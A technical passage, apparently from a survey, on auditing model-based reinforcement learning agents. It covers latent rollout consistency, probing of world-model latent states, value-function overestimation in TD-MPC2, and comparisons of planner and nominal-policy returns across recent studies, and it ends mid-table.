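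Raw errors in latent space have no common unit, so an error of 0.2 in one model can't be compared with 0.2 in another. *AnyGoal* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. It trains a model on one set of trajectories, then measures how much the rollout error changes on trajectories with shifted goals. An auditor can likewise compare a model's error on recorded, random and planned actions from the same starting states. If the error is much larger on planned actions, the test on recorded data was too easy.

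### Latent rollout consistency and faithful models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a definition of what a world model would have to get right. Let f be the true transition, so that f(s, a) is the environment state after action a in state s. Let f̂ be the learned world model, and let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. The world model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

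- **Dynamics equivariance:** f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a. Predicting in latent space gives the same result as acting in the environment and then encoding.
- **State sufficiency:** r gives different latent states for different environment states, so no information about the state is lost.

They measure violations of equivariance with latent rollout consistency (LRC). For each coordinate j of the latent state, they compare the imagined value ẑ_j at horizon H with the encoded value z_j across all test episodes:

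R²_j = 1 − [ sum of (z_j − ẑ_j)² ] / [ sum of (z_j − mean of z_j)² ]

LRC(H) is the average of these scores over all coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's variance. A perfect model scores 100 per cent at every horizon. A model that always predicts the average latent state scores zero, and any model less accurate than that scores below zero.

With this weighting, the variances cancel and LRC becomes one minus the ratio of total squared error to total variance. A few coordinates that vary a lot can therefore dominate the score. If the model exactly predicts one coordinate with a variance of 99, but does no better than guessing the average of another with a variance of 1, LRC is 99 per cent, even if the second coordinate is the one the value function depends on.

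LRC also depends on the test episodes. A mean squared error of 1 gives an LRC of 90 per cent if the latent states have a variance of 10, but only 50 per cent if their variance is 2. In a random environment, even a perfect model would score below 100 per cent, because it can't predict which outcome will occur.

The second condition needs a separate test, since an encoder that gave nearly the same latent state to every situation would make those states easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use state decoding. They freeze the agent and train a probe, a small neural network, to read each physical quantity from the latent state. They train it on 80 per cent of the episodes and test it on the rest. They report the error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so 100 per cent means that the latent state didn't help the probe. A low error supports state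 sufficiency but can't prove it.

### High reward with poor rollouts

The study covers DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and moving a two-link arm to a target (Reacher). For each task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each agent on camera images and, separately, on the simulator's true state, with four random seeds for each type of input. They tested the world models on 1,000 episodes per task, each with 100 random actions. Because DreamerV3's world model samples its predictions randomly, they averaged 500 imagined rollouts from each starting point.

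DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their imagined rollouts were wrong after a few steps. Rollouts from image input deteriorated faster than those from true states and approached the persistence baseline. The probes recovered positions well in most conditions, with errors of 0 to 7 per cent, but velocities less well, with errors of 3 to 22 per cent. A single image doesn't reveal velocity, so the agent has to work it out from several. Prediction errors were largest at high speeds, so an average over all states understates the error during fast movement.

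| CartPole agent and input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity decoding error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3, images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2, images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM, images | 96.7% | 10.2% |

LeWM shows the opposite mismatch. Its rollouts from images were very consistent over ten steps, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it was given true states. Swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which the study measured consistency, so consistent short rollouts were not enough to plan the whole movement.

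To find out how much of the problem came from missing velocity, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image-based CartPole agents the true velocities. TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent, but its reward hardly changed. DreamerV3 did not benefit. In another experiment, they replaced the images with the true state, passed through a reversible scrambling function of up to three layers. LeWM solved the task with one layer but failed with two, even though the scrambling lost no information. A low LRC can therefore result from problems in the encoder, the world model or both, and the score alone does not identify which.

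Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider claim in their abstract that none of the agents solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That seems too strong, because LeWM with true states had an LRC of 99.9 per cent after 30 steps and did well at the task. The comparison between agents is also uneven, because half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own experience. Unfamiliar actions can't fully explain the difference, since both did well on the same actions when they had true states. But the test doesn't show how accurate TD-MPC2 is on the plans its own planner considers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, and leave the question open for random and more complex environments.

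### Why consistency, decoding and reward belong together

In one experiment from the same study, the planner uses the true CartPole simulator instead of a learned model, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider add increasing amounts of noise to one thing at a time.

| Damage | State decoding | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transitions, latent state equal to the true state | Perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
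| Noisy transitions, latent state a reversible scrambling of the true state | Poor with a linear probe, perfect with a nonlinear one | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Noisy encoder, exact transitions | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

An auditor who relied on decoding would miss the noisy transitions, because the latent state still contains the right information at each step and only the predictions are wrong. A linear probe does badly on the scrambled state even before any noise is added, so it would wrongly flag a perfect model. With the noisy encoder, a small error at the start grows over the rollout and ruins LRC, but the agent still performs well, presumably because it replans after every action. An auditor who measured only reward would miss this fault, while one who measured only LRC would wrongly conclude that the agent performs badly.

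An overall latent score can also miss an error in the one quantity that matters. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three LeWM models on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The test compared how different motor commands changed the robot's speed five steps later, in the simulator and in the model. Before attributing an error to the world model, Vakalis checked whether a probe could read the speed from latent states of real observations, and whether the same probe could detect the real effects of the commands. If either check fails, a poor imagined result could come from the encoder or the probe.

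All three models passed both checks, but their imagined effects were less accurate than a prediction of no effect: their R² was between −6.33 and −3.36, while predicting no effect would score about zero. A general measure of latent error would have missed this error, because the overall change in the latent state pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. However, the part of the change that the speed probe reads was almost unrelated to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

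The result needs some caution because the probe explained only 13 to 20 per cent of the variation in the real effects, so the second check was not very demanding. The severe failure also did not appear in five models of another type, PreJEPA, or in two of three LeWM models on a different task. In all of these cases, though, the probe was still less accurate on the imagined outcome than on the real one. The practical lesson is to separately test a few quantities that the task depends on, such as the robot's speed.

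The auditor also has to read the right part of the latent state. Vakalis found that in DreamerV3, the current values of the task quantities could be read reliably from the probabilities of the random part of the latent state, but not from a sample of that part or from the deterministic part. Probing the wrong part would make the model appear to have lost information it still has.

### What studies of MuZero's model found

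Researchers found similar problems in MuZero earlier. In 2021, de Vries and colleagues showed that its imagined and encoded paths drift apart. This did not settle whether the predictions used for planning were wrong. He and colleagues tested that directly in 2023. For a fixed sequence of h actions from a state, they measured

| (r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1)) − (r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r̂_(h−1)) |

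where r is the real reward at each step and r̂ the reward that the model predicts. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the signed difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce, then took its absolute value.

They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Even for the agent's own policy, which had collected the training data, the error was near zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the one used in training (ten steps, or five in Breakout). They then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

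Many of those sequences are ones no sensible policy would follow, so He and colleagues also used copies of the model saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They were less clearly large in Breakout, where policies may not earn noticeably different rewards within five steps. An agent that plans with such a model may fail to identify a better policy, however long it searches.

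To see how much this limits planning, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all moves as equally likely. They also replaced the value function with random rollouts inside the model, so that the result depended on the model alone. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than the same search with the true simulator. When the policy network again steered the search towards moves that the model predicts better, planning outperformed the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

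In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied how MuZero can play so well with its learned model. They trained it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong), and added a decoder to view the positions it imagined. In the board games, the decoded positions still followed the real game after long rollouts, with some blurred or misplaced stones. In the Atari games, they were reliable only up to about five steps, the length used in training. The agents differed from standard MuZero in having the decoder and, in Atari, an extra penalty that aligned imagined and encoded states. Adding the decoder had little overall effect on how well they played.

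Part of the answer is that the search averages the values of many imagined positions. In Go, some of these values were too high and others too low, so their average was more accurate than the separate estimates. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in one direction, but they stopped growing. An error that raises every move's value equally does not change which move has the highest value.

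A planner can exploit the errors that favour one move over another in every imagined future, because averaging can't remove them. Guei and colleagues found that more search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. An auditor should therefore test the model at the depths the largest permitted search will reach, even if the agent normally searches less.

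### Weak models behind strong agents

The MuZero studies did not show whether Dreamer-style agents, which learn a policy from imagined rollouts, have the same weakness. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested DreamerV3 and four other agents that train this way. They froze each agent's final world model and trained a policy from scratch entirely inside it, using the agent's own training method. They then ran each new policy for 20 games of real Pong, in which scores range from −21 to 21.

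| Agent | Real score of the original policy | Real score of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The gap also appeared beyond Pong when Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, which required too much compute. The new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers trained each agent only once per game, so individual scores could change with another seed, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

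In another test, an independently trained Pong player chose the actions inside each frozen model. Balls vanished or changed direction for no reason, and paddles disappeared or did not respond. Rollouts from the agents' original policies had looked normal in the same models. An auditor who watches only the agent's own policy can therefore overestimate the model's accuracy, and should include at least one policy that had no part in the training.

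Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model may only need to be accurate near the agent's current behaviour, because training keeps correcting it with new data. They tested this by freezing the model partway through training while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, and TWISTER got slightly worse, but Simulus did not, and STORM showed no steady trend. Constant correction seems to be part of the explanation, at least for some agents.

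Training a new policy inside a frozen world model is a useful audit test, but the auditor needs to compare the policy's return inside the model with its score in the real environment. If the return is high and the real score is low, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. If both are low, the model may have been too poor for any policy to learn from.

### Testing a model that only has to predict value

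MuZero's model is meant to be value-equivalent, so its latent states need not be faithful to the environment. If the model gives correct values for every plan the agent considers, a low LRC or a velocity that can't be read from the latent state does no harm. But a developer can't assume that training has produced such a model, since He and colleagues found errors even for the policy that collected the data.

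For such a model, the auditor should test whether the world model changes a plan's score. This means computing the score twice with the same value function:

- **Imagined score:** r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V(ẑ_H)
- **Score after acting:** r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(z_H)

The imagined score uses the predicted rewards and the imagined final state, ẑ_H. The score after acting uses the real rewards and the latent state encoded from the real final observation, z_H. Guei and colleagues compared values in this way, and He and colleagues compared rewards. In a random environment, the auditor has to repeat the real run and average the results.

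Suppose a plan has a horizon of three steps, γ = 0.99, and its predicted rewards are correct. If the value function gives 63 for the imagined final state but 60 for the real one, the error in the predicted state raises the plan's score by 0.99³ × 3 ≈ 2.91. If the value function gives 63 for both, the world model has not changed the score, even if the two latent states look very different. The value function could still be wrong about both states, which this test can't detect.

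Checking reward predictions alone is not enough. Vakalis compared five published sizes of TD-MPC2 on the running task and found that their reward errors were all small and nearly the same. But models with larger errors in predicting the robot's motion generally had lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between motion error and return. The largest model predicted motion worst and its return collapsed, although its reward predictions were among the best. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but these results are a good reason to keep testing physical quantities alongside rewards and values.

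Choosing which policies to test is harder. The guarantee of optimal planning would require checking every deterministic policy, which no audit could do. A realistic test covers the plans the agent can consider. For TD-MPC2, these include the candidates from every round of the search, because an error in an early round can misdirect later ones. For MuZero, they are the move sequences in the search tree, including rarely visited ones. For DreamerV3, the auditor can use the current actor, earlier saved copies of it and slightly altered versions.

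Passing the test shows only that the model is adequate for the plans and reward tested. On a new task, the values may depend on details the model didn't need to predict for the old one. LeWM learns without a reward, so value equivalence doesn't justify its prediction errors. Its planner needs accurate predictions of whatever quantities the next goal involves.

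## Testing the value function against real returns

A value function's estimate for a state has a definite right answer, which is the average return its policy would earn from there over endlessly many runs. An auditor can approximate that answer by running the policy many times and averaging the results, a method known as Monte Carlo estimation. With a simulator that can return to a saved situation, the procedure is:

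1. Choose the states to test and save each of them, as in the test of the world model.
2. Record the value function's estimate for each state.
3. From each state, run the policy that the value function describes many times, with new random seeds.
4. In every run, add up the real rewards, discounted by the same γ as in training.
5. Average these returns and subtract the average from the estimate.

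The value error is the value function's estimate for a state minus the real return from that state, so it is positive when the value function overestimates the state. The auditor should report the error's sign, size and uncertainty.

Small mismatches between the value estimate and the runs can make an accurate estimate look wrong. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learn the value of a policy that picks its actions partly at random, so the runs must also sample actions instead of always taking the most likely one. Many benchmark setups repeat each action for two simulator steps but apply the discount once per decision, so an auditor who discounts every simulator step will get the return wrong.

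If the agent has several value networks, the auditor also has to specify which value estimate is being tested. TD-MPC2 has five networks. As Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) explain in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, its planner averages the estimates of two networks picked at random, while its training target uses the lower estimate from a random pair. If the five networks give 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, the planner's estimate averages 60 and the training estimate averages 55. An audit for exploitation should test the planner's estimate, because the agent uses it to choose between plans.

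### How many runs, and how long

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual returns divided by the square root of the number of runs. If returns from one state have a standard deviation of 20, then 100 runs give a standard error of 20/√100 = 2, and the true value lies within about 4 of the measured average with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the value function gives 63 and the runs average 60. The value error is 3, but the 95 per cent range is −1 to 7, so the auditor can't yet claim overestimation. With 400 runs and the same average, the range would be 1 to 5. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, one run is enough.

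Averaging the signed error over many states removes most of this noise, but it also lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. Averaging the absolute error avoids the cancellation but doesn't remove the noise. With a standard error of 2 at every state, even a perfect value function would show an average absolute error of 1.6. Reporting both averages is safest, with the noise level next to the absolute one.

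Returns from states in the same episode are not independent, because they depend on many of the same random events. A hundred episodes of 500 states each therefore provide 100 independent observations, not 50,000, and the standard error should be based on the 100. It also covers only the randomness between episodes. Retraining the same agent from another seed may produce a different value function.

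Cutting runs short causes a systematic error. For an agent that earns 1 at every step, stopping after T steps leaves out γ^T/(1 − γ) of the return:

| Steps before the cut | Missing return, γ = 0.99 (true return 100) | Missing return, γ = 0.997 (true return 333) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6 | 247 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 16.5 |

When a time limit cuts off positive rewards, the measured return is too low and an accurate value function appears to overestimate. This mistake is easy to make on benchmarks. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes test tasks with a fixed episode length and no other condition that ends an episode, so the value function counts rewards beyond the time limit as if the task went on forever. At γ = 0.99, an episode of 500 decisions is long enough if the test begins at the start. But a state 450 decisions into the episode has only 50 left. With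 a reward of 1 per decision, those 50 yield 39.5 of the discounted total of 100, so a perfect estimate would look 60.5 too high. The auditor should switch off the time limit or test only early states. If the episode ends because the task itself is over, as when a game finishes, the measured return is complete.

### The planner's return is the wrong yardstick

The most common mistake is to compare any agent's value estimate with the return the agent earns in normal use. This comparison works for DreamerV3, but TD-MPC2's value function estimates the return from following the nominal policy, not the planner.

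Suppose the value function gives 60 for some state, the nominal policy really earns 40 from there and the planner earns 60. An auditor who compares the estimate with the planner's return finds no error at all, although the value function overestimates its own policy by 20. In general:

estimate − planner's return = value error − (planner's return − nominal policy's return)

The more the planner outperforms the nominal policy, the more overestimation this comparison hides. The comparison can also make a perfect value function look wrong. In this example, a perfect value function would give 40 and appear to underestimate by 20.

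The gap between the two policies can be enormous. Spieler and Behnke ran trained TD-MPC2 agents with and without the planner and report these average episode returns, without discounting:

| Task | With the planner | Nominal policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 595 | 551 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 |
| Humanoid Walk | 899 | 142 |
| Run, humanoid with hands | 136 | 8 |

The mistake could hide almost any overestimate on the walking tasks, but it would matter little on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright.

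The planner's return is still useful as a one-sided test. If the planner does at least as well as the nominal policy and the estimate exceeds the planner's return, the value function must be overestimating. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen in agents other than TD-MPC2. An estimate below the planner's return doesn't show whether the value function is overestimating.

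### What the TD-M(PC)² study measured

Lin and colleagues made the correct comparison for TD-MPC2. They estimated the true value as the average discounted return of 100 episodes in which the nominal policy acted alone from the task's starting states. They compared this with the value function's average estimate at the start of an episode, with actions from the same policy, and averaged the results over three training seeds.

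| Task | Numbers per action | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand, a one-legged robot | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | nearly 40 | 231% |
| Slide, humanoid with hands | 61 | 746% |
| Run, humanoid with hands | 61 | 2,159% |

All four errors are overestimates. On the harder tasks they did not shrink towards zero as training went on.

The percentages exaggerate the differences between tasks if, as seems likely, they are relative to the true return. An estimate of 45 for a true return of 2 is 43 too high, or 2,150 per cent. An estimate of 103 for a true return of 60 is also 43 too high, but that is only 72 per cent. Spieler and Behnke's figures suggest that the nominal policy barely moves the humanoid in the running task, so the true return there is probably tiny. The planner adds and compares returns rather than percentages, so an auditor should also give the error in units of return.

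The choice of starting states also matters. Lin and colleagues argue that stored states would be misleading because they come from older policies, and that errors passed back through temporal-difference learning accumulate at the start of an episode, which makes overestimation easier to detect there. However, starting states are not necessarily representative of the states at the end of a three-step plan.

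### Why planning can leave the errors in place

An agent that acts on its value function usually corrects overestimates, because it goes where the estimate is too high, receives less than expected and lowers the estimate. Lin and colleagues use a small world of six states, two of them final, to show how a planner can prevent this correction. The value function overrates the worse final state. When the agent starts on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds the better final state and earns 10. It never visits the overrated state, so the error remains. When the agent starts on the right, that error leads it to the worse final state.

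Suppose the good final state is worth 10 and the bad one 2, but the value function gives 12 for the bad one. When the planner starts on the left, the step towards the good state also earns a reward of 5, so it compares 5 + 10 with 12 and chooses the good state. An agent that looked only at the values of the final states would compare 10 with 12, choose the bad state once and learn from the mistake. The planner keeps the error until it starts on the right, where the step towards the good state earns no reward. There it compares 10 with 12, chooses the bad state and gets 2.

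The example proves only that the correction is delayed, because the planner can also correct the estimate once it has started on the right and received a lower return than estimated. For the claim that the errors persist, Lin and colleagues rely on a theorem that gives an upper limit on the gap between planner and nominal policy, based on the gap and value error in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the limit multiplies the previous gap by 66. They conclude that one can always expect a relatively large gap, but an upper limit can't show that the gap is large.

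Another theorem links the gap to how much the two policies differ, but it is just as weak in practice. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1, a gap of 50 in return guarantees only that the two policies' action probabilities differ somewhere by 0.25 percentage points. The evidence for persistence is therefore mainly experimental. Lin and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on the humanoid running task for two million steps with horizons of H = 1 and H = 3. The value error grew almost linearly with H = 1, while with H = 3 it grew faster at first and then slowed down.

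Their other main result is the bound on the planning agent's shortfall, already mentioned for its looseness. Its form is more useful to an auditor than its size:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² × ε ]

Here ε is the largest value error, ε_p is the loss from imperfect search, and C depends only on the world model. If ε_m is the largest total variation distance between predicted and true next states, and R_max and V_max are the largest possible reward and value, then

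C = ε_m × [ R_max (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γ^(H−1)) + γ^H H V_max ]

The terms in the bound add, so an accurate world model does not reduce the value term. An auditor who has passed the world model still has to test the value function and needs a separate result for it. The bound has no term for the reward predictor because the proof assumes that the agent knows the reward.

### The policy constraint and what it changed

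If the trouble comes from a nominal policy that strays from the planner's data, one remedy is to hold it closer. TD-MPC2 trains its nominal policy to pick actions with a high estimated value, plus a small bonus for randomness. TD-M(PC)² adds a third term, so the policy maximises the average of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

where π is the nominal policy and μ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action when the agent stored that situation. With β = 1, the policy pays a price for actions the planner was unlikely to take. The planner itself stays free to explore. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it switches on only after the estimated values have risen above a threshold, because constraining the policy too early sometimes made it fail.

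Lin and colleagues found that value overestimation fell markedly on all four tasks. On a set of humanoid tasks, the average return at the end of training was more than double TD-MPC2's. On seven tasks from another benchmark, the average gain was slight, with clear improvements for the dog robot and little change for a simpler humanoid. A weaker constraint (β = 0.05) worked about as well, as did a version whose nominal policy imitated the planner's stored actions and ignored the value function. This supports the view that the improvement comes from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

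Value error may fall after such a change because the value function has become more accurate or because the new policy's value is easier to learn. The constraint probably has both effects, and either one helps the planner, but an auditor shouldn't take the lower error as proof that the new value function would accurately estimate the old policy's value.

The benefit also does not extend to every task. In the comparison by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, TD-M(PC)² raised the humanoid's return from 196 to 852 on the running task and from 210 to 902 on the slide, but on the hard version of a balancing task it earned 98, compared with 102 for TD-MPC2.

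### Other diagnoses of the same mismatch

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, started from the same gap but described the harm differently. They compared the real returns of TD-MPC2's planner and nominal policy over five seeds. The two performed about equally well in Walker Run, but in Humanoid Run and Dog Run the planner did well and the nominal policy did poorly. They also measured how much higher the agent scored the planner's final plan than the plans suggested by the nominal policy. This difference kept growing during training in the two harder tasks. Because the scores are the agent's own, the difference alone could reflect exploitation, but the planner's higher real returns show that at least part of the gain was real.

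Wang and colleagues conclude that the last term of each plan's score is based on a policy that is too weak. The score is calculated as if the nominal policy takes over after three steps, but the agent will actually keep planning. An estimate can therefore be exactly right for the nominal policy and still be too low for scoring plans. They call the resulting estimates inaccurate, but they did not compare any estimate with real returns.

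This problem and the overestimation that Lin and colleagues measured can occur together and affect the score in opposite directions. In the earlier example, with an estimate of 60 and real returns of 40 and 60, they cancel exactly. In other states they may not, which can change which plan scores highest. An auditor should therefore report both the value error and the gap between the planner's and the nominal policy's returns for each state.

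Wang and colleagues' agent, Bootstrapped MPC (BMPC), trains its nominal policy to imitate the planner, then learns the value of that improved policy. To keep the planner's examples up to date, it occasionally replans from a few stored states, which make up less than 1% of the training samples. The imitating policy performed nearly as well as the planner.

The most informative experiment, run on Dog Run and Humanoid Run, tested two uses of the better policy separately. Performance did not improve when the better policy only supplied candidate plans to the planner and the value function still estimated the old policy's returns, but it rose when the value function estimated the better policy's returns. This is good evidence that the value function was the bottleneck, whether it overestimated or underestimated returns.

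Spieler and Behnke tested the competing accounts directly on Dog Run, using the method of Lin and colleagues with 100 episodes and three seeds. TD-MPC2 overestimated returns early in training, though by less than in the earlier study, and underestimated them by the end. BMPC's errors were smaller. TD-MPC2 trained without a planner also had small errors, which fits the idea that the mismatch causes the errors. However, that agent performed worse, since an accurate value function is little help when the policy is poor.

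| | Compared | Found on hard tasks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Estimate with nominal policy's return | Large, lasting overestimation | Planner's data leaves out what the nominal policy would do |
| Wang and colleagues | Planner's return with nominal policy's return | Large gap | Value function describes too weak a policy |
| Spieler and Behnke | Estimate with real return | Overestimation turning into underestimation | Mismatch, but more complex than steady overestimation |

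All of them blame the mismatch, and Chang and colleagues add an experiment that supports this. In an agent called MR.Q, which normally acts without a planner, letting a planner collect the data was enough to cause overestimation. They disagree about whether TD-MPC2's errors keep the same sign. The results may not contradict each other, because Lin and colleagues tested Dog-Trot, not Dog Run, and neither study used more than three seeds for the dog. The difference is a good reason to measure value error at several points in training, since a single measurement near the change from overestimation to underestimation would have found almost no error.

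Spieler and Behnke also ran BMPC's stronger policy and used the TD-MPC2 value functions to estimate its returns. The value function trained without a planner gave almost the same low value to every episode. The one trained with a planner gave closer estimates, but they were still below the actual returns. They suggest that the value functions had not been trained on good enough behaviour. That may be right, but this comparison can't measure value error, because each value function estimates what its own, weaker policy would earn after the first action, and even a perfect estimate should be lower than BMPC's return.

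The two remedies carry different risks. TD-M(PC)² pulls the policy towards actions in the data, which become outdated as the planner improves. BMPC uses fresh plans, but *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that these can reintroduce actions the agent has not trained on.

### Which states to test

| States | What their value error shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed from storage | Whether the value function fits the situations it trained on | They come from many older policies |
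| Freshly visited by the nominal policy | Accuracy along the path the value function describes | The planner may never go there |
| Freshly visited by the planner | Accuracy where the agent operates | Still not where the planner reads the value |
| Ends of imagined plans | Accuracy of the number that decides between plans | Expensive, and some have no real counterpart |

Low error on replayed states with high error on fresh ones suggests that the value function does not generalise. For exploitation, the ends of imagined plans matter most. To test one, the auditor saves the simulator, records a candidate plan, executes its actions and then runs the nominal policy many times from wherever the robot has ended up. The total error in the plan's last term then splits in two:

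V(ẑ_H) − J = [ V(ẑ_H) − V(z_H) ] + [ V(z_H) − J ]

where ẑ_H and z_H are again the imagined and the encoded final state, and J is the nominal policy's average return from there. In the earlier example the value function gave 63 for the imagined state and 60 for the real one. If the nominal policy earns 55 from that real state, the total error is 8, of which the world model's prediction accounts for 3 and the value function for 5.

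The auditor should test randomly sampled candidates as well as the winner, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate is enough to make its score look too high. Testing every candidate is impractical, since six rounds of 512 candidates with 100 runs each would take over 300,000 runs for a single decision. Testing ten candidates from each of fifty decisions, with 20 runs per candidate, takes 10,000 runs, and each run is fast because the nominal policy does no search.

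Even a careful average over such states does not show whether planning helps. Chang and colleagues compared the whole plan score, including predicted rewards, with real returns. The errors were similar in size for MR.Q and TD-MPC2, but adding a planner made MR.Q worse on a set of simulated control tasks and improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all of them.

### When an imagined state has no real counterpart

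An imagined latent state may not match any state the encoder would produce. If a sequence of actions led to it, the auditor can still execute those actions and use the real situation they lead to, however different it looks. In a random environment, the auditor again has to average over repeated runs. That average is also the right comparison for a value-equivalent model, even though one of its imagined states may represent several real outcomes.

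Some latent states can't be reached by any sequence of legal actions. MuZero's search can follow moves that the rules of the game forbid, and an auditor can also construct latent states directly by adjusting their numbers. An unreachable state has no true value, so its value error is undefined, and the auditor should count such states separately instead of guessing their values. The nearest latent state from a real observation is a poor substitute, since two states can be close in latent space and differ in value.

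Disagreement among the value networks can flag cases where the value estimate may be wrong. In BMPC on Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and absolute value error when the nominal policy or the usual planner acted, and 0.46 when their own planner did. Boyalakuntla and colleagues use a planner that lowers the score of plans on which the networks disagree, but they caution that disagreement is not a calibrated estimate of the error.

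### When the environment cannot be reset

On a physical robot, the auditor can let the planner act for a random number of steps, then hand control to the nominal policy and record the discounted return from then on. Each handover gives one return from a state the planner visits. A single return is too noisy to judge the value estimate for one state, but the average error over many handovers is reliable. A weak nominal policy may damage the robot.

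If the nominal policy can't run at all, the auditor has to fall back on off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's return from episodes that another policy collected. Importance sampling, the basic method, multiplies each recorded return by a weight:

w = π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × …

Here π is the nominal policy and μ is the policy that acted. Episodes that π was more likely than μ to produce get more weight. The weighted average is correct in expectation if the logs contain the true action probabilities and μ had some chance of taking every action that π might take. TD-M(PC)² stores the planner's distribution for training, which makes the weights easier to compute.

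The main obstacle is how widely the weights vary. A common measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size, (sum of w)²/(sum of w²). If 99 of 100 episodes have a weight of 0.5 and the other has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about four.

The effective sample size shrinks much faster for planned robot actions. Suppose both policies draw each number in an action from a normal distribution with the same spread, but with means one standard deviation apart. Each number then divides the expected effective sample size by about 2.7 at every step. The humanoid's actions have 61 numbers, so a single step divides it by 3 × 10²⁶. With one number per action and means a tenth of a standard deviation apart, 100 steps divide it by only 2.7. Importance sampling can therefore work when the two policies are nearly the same, but the auditor needs it more when they differ.

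Other methods train a new value function on the logs, or run the nominal policy inside a learned model. They avoid the extreme weights, but they have to predict the results of actions the planner rarely took, and Lin and colleagues expect the original value function to fail on those same actions. If the new estimate agrees with the old one, both may share the same error. The Bellman error measures how far an estimate is from the next reward plus the discounted next estimate. It can't replace real returns either, because it compares the value function largely with itself.

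Logs allow two firm tests for overestimation. First, an estimate is too high under any policy if it exceeds the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. Second, the one-sided test against the planner's return still works. Smaller overestimates can go unnoticed until someone runs the nominal policy.

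## Testing whether the learned parts agree with one another

A test against real returns needs many runs from each state, which the environment may not allow. An easier check uses only the agent's learned parts. The auditor estimates one state's value in several ways, some relying mostly on the value function and others more on the world model and reward predictor, and measures how much the estimates differ.

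### The k-step estimates

From a latent state z₀, the auditor first records the value function's direct estimate, V(z₀). The world model then imagines one step, and the auditor adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the imagined next state. After k imagined steps, the estimate is

V_k(z₀) = r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r̂_(k−1) + γ^k V(ẑ_k)

V₀ is the direct estimate, and V_k depends more on the world model and the reward predictor as k increases. By the Bellman equation, all the estimates are equal if the learned parts are exact. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) proposes the disagreement among the estimates, calculated as the standard deviation of V₀ to V_n, as a measure of what the agent doesn't know.

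Suppose γ = 0.9, all predicted rewards are zero and the auditor imagines two steps.

| Values of the starting state and the two imagined states | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
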